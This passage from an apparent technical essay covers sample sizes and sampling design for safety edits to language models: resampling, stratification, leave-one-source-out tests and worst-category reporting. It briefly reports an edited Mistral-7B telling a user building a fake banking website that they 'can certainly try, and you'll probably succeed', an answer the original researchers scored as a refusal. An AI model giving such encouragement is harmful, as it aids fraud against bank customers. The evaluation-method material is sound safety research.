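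Their other objection is that a sample's value depends on its purpose. The critics had calculated that 250,000 responses estimated the national vaccination rate only as accurately as a random sample of 20. Reinhart and Tibshirani found that even on one of the survey's worst days, matching its ranking of the states would have taken a random sample of nearly 4,000. Selecting weights also involves ranking, so a contrast set might rank weights better than it estimates an average. A safety team can't calculate ρ for its own examples without knowing the true average, so Meng's formula is useful mainly as a warning against relying on sample size.

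### The sizes that researchers use

Uppaal and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on how the number of examples affects a weight edit. They applied ProFS and DPO to GPT-2 using different numbers of sentence pairs. The table gives the model's toxicity afterwards, with the standard deviation over three random draws in brackets.

| Pairs | ProFS | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0% | 48.0% |
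| 5 | 40.7% (4.1) | 47.9% (4.2) |
| 50 | 30.6% (3.5) | 47.4% (3.3) |
| 500 | 26.8% (0.9) | 37.6% (1.0) |
| 1,000 | 26.6% (0.7) | 37.6% (0.5) |

Five pairs helped, but the results varied so much that ten pairs did slightly worse (42.6%). Between 500 and 1,000 pairs, the improvement was smaller than the variation between draws, so more pairs from this dataset would hardly help. This doesn't show that 500 pairs are enough for toxicity in general. The remaining toxicity could come from kinds of language that the dataset lacks, from the limit of two directions, or from parts of the model that ProFS doesn't edit. Uppaal and colleagues also found that other draws of 50 and 500 pairs led to nearly the same projection as a reference draw. They concluded that the choice of samples doesn't affect ProFS, but they drew all these pairs from one dataset of about 24,600.

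UWM uses 400 items per concept, or 8,000 in total, which is about 5% of ViSU's training data. Scores vary by about 0.1 points between draws of calibration items, which is small compared with the gain of 3.3 points in group safety. However, D'Incà and colleagues don't state how many sets they drew, and a stable score doesn't prove that the edits changed the same weights. The choice of test items probably matters more than the choice of calibration items, because with about 5,000 test items, a score of 4.5% has a standard error of roughly 0.3 points.

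For steering vectors, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* suggests about 150 pairs. For most of its 36 behaviours, vectors from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs raised this above 0.95. (The smaller sets were subsets of the 500, which makes the agreement look somewhat better than it is.) Random errors in many dimensions are nearly at right angles to the true vector, so the cosine with the source's own average is roughly

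cos θ ≈ 1/√(1 + τ²/(n‖v_s‖²))

where n is now the number of pairs and τ² the variance of the differences within them. If 150 pairs give a cosine of 0.95, reaching 0.99 would take about 800.

In their study of safety regions, Li and colleagues used a fixed number of prompts for each method (128 for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for SafeNeuron), so they can't say whether larger sets would produce regions that overlap more. The source of the prompts did have a clear effect. With SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, after they removed the neurons that ordinary tasks use, the IoU between any two of the nine PKU-SafeRLHF regions was at least 0.10 higher than the IoU between any of those regions and the one from the original dataset.

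Redraws from one source measure only the variance term, so the resulting edits may agree closely and still share every gap in the source.

### When the test has the same gap

Separate test items can't reveal a gap if the same kind of request is missing from both the training and test sets. UWM takes its calibration examples from ViSU's training data, its settings from a held-out validation set, and its safety scores from ViSU's test data. The pictures that LLaVA described also came from ViSU. An edit that ignored forged invoices would lose no points on these tests. The 17 outside datasets test accuracy, not safety. Safe-CLIP worked far better on ViSU's prompts than on those of real users, which shows how much an outside safety test can matter.

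ProFS has a more independent safety test. Uppaal and colleagues measure toxicity with a separate collection, RealToxicityPrompts, using the 1,199 prompts most likely to provoke toxic text. The fluency test is less independent because it uses the same Wikipedia corpus as the non-toxic sentences, so it might not reveal damage to the model's dialogue or computer code.

Uppaal and colleagues also edited Mistral-7B with a broader set of preferences and tested it on a few harmful requests that contained no offensive words. The model declined to help a user get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi network. It told another user, who wanted to build a fake banking website, "you can certainly try, and you'll probably succeed". The researchers present both answers as refusals. Two examples are weak evidence, but a toxicity score would miss failures like the second.

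### A procedure for finding the fault

The procedure below combines survey practice with checks that researchers have tried separately on edits. Nobody seems to have applied all of it to a single safety edit.

| Step | What it can detect | What it misses | Use on safety edits so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the population | Sources that don't match the edit's purpose | Harms that nobody thought of | Rarely explicit; borrowed from surveys |
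| Stratify and allocate | Categories with few or no examples | Differences within a category | UWM draws equal numbers per concept |
| Resample | Random variation | Faults throughout the source | ProFS, UWM and steering vectors |
| Leave out one source | Dependence on one collection | Gaps common to all sources | Comparisons between datasets, but apparently no full test |
| Leave out one harm | Failure to carry over to a new harm | Harms unlike any in the set | Overlap of parameters between harms |
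| Vary disputed labels | Dependence on contested judgements | Mistakes that all annotators make | Random label swaps only |
| Report the worst category | Failures that an average hides | Categories absent from the test | Some results by kind of harm |

The team should start by writing down which harms, languages and formats the edit should handle, which harmless requests it should leave alone, and roughly how common each is. If it chooses datasets first, it will tend to design the edit for whatever requests they contain.

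The safety team then divides the population into strata, such as fraud requests in Bengali, and decides how many examples to collect from each. If stratum k has a share W_k of the population, a variance τ_k² and n_k examples, the variance of the weighted average is Σ W_k²τ_k²/n_k. In the two-harm example, 100 examples drawn at random give a variance of 0.355, while exactly 70 of A and 30 of B give 0.288. Taking 50 of each raises the overall variance to 0.334 but reduces the variance of B's own average from 0.96 to 0.58. Survey statisticians often use Neyman allocation, which makes n_k proportional to W_kτ_k, to get the most precise overall average. The team should also set a minimum number of examples for rare harms, then use weights to restore the intended proportions when it computes the edit.

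To measure random variation, the team resamples its examples within each stratum, with replacement, and recomputes the edit perhaps 100 times. This procedure, called the bootstrap, takes little compute for training-free edits. With 500 pairs on GPT-2, ProFS took 16 seconds and DPO took 187. For a steering vector, the team can compare the angles between the recomputed versions, and for a list of weights it can count how often each weight appears. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, compares subspaces by their principal angles, the angles between their best-matching directions. The team should also test how some of the resulting models behave, because different parameters can have the same effect.

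Resampling examples one by one can make the margins of error too narrow when the examples share an origin. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026), which studies pairs of mathematical structures, avoids this by resampling the structures instead of the pairs. The equivalent for a contrast set is to resample whole groups, such as all the prompts that a model wrote from the same seed examples. Suppose 128 prompts form 32 groups of four, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group. The variance of their average is then 1 + (4 − 1) × 0.5 = 2.5 times as large as for independent prompts, so the average is about as precise as one from 51 independent prompts.

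Next, the team recomputes the edit without one of its sources, tests the result on requests from that source, and repeats this for each source. The team must also remove any copies of the omitted source's requests from the other collections. Because omitting a source makes the set smaller, the team should compare the result with an edit computed after removing the same number of examples at random. In Li and colleagues' experiment on the order of datasets, the overlap seemed to converge until they added a different source, which shows why testing on omitted sources is needed.

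The same method works for harms. If an edit computed without any fraud examples still makes the model refuse fraud requests, it may also work on harms that no source covers. In the two-harm example, an edit computed from A alone would fail this test. The team should still compute the final edit using every harm for which it has examples.

When annotators disagree about some requests, the team can compute the edit four ways: with all of those requests labelled unsafe, with all labelled safe, with all dropped, and with labels drawn at random in proportion to the votes. If the model's behaviour hardly differs between these versions, the disagreement doesn't matter much for this edit. If it differs a lot, the team has to decide its policy, and collecting more examples won't settle that. A similar comparison can show whether a robust mean has discarded a rare harm along with the errors.

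The last step is to report the worst category beside the average, for both harmful and harmless requests. If a model refuses 95% of harmful requests in 19 categories but only 5% in the twentieth, the average is still 90.5%. Failure rates are harder to measure in categories with few test requests. A model that makes no mistakes on 30 requests could still have a failure rate of nearly 10%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 requests without a failure. Picking out the worst result also overstates the failure rate. If the true rate is 10% in all 20 categories and the team tests 50 requests in each, the worst category will typically show about 18% by chance. Testing that category again on new requests helps separate a real weakness from chance.
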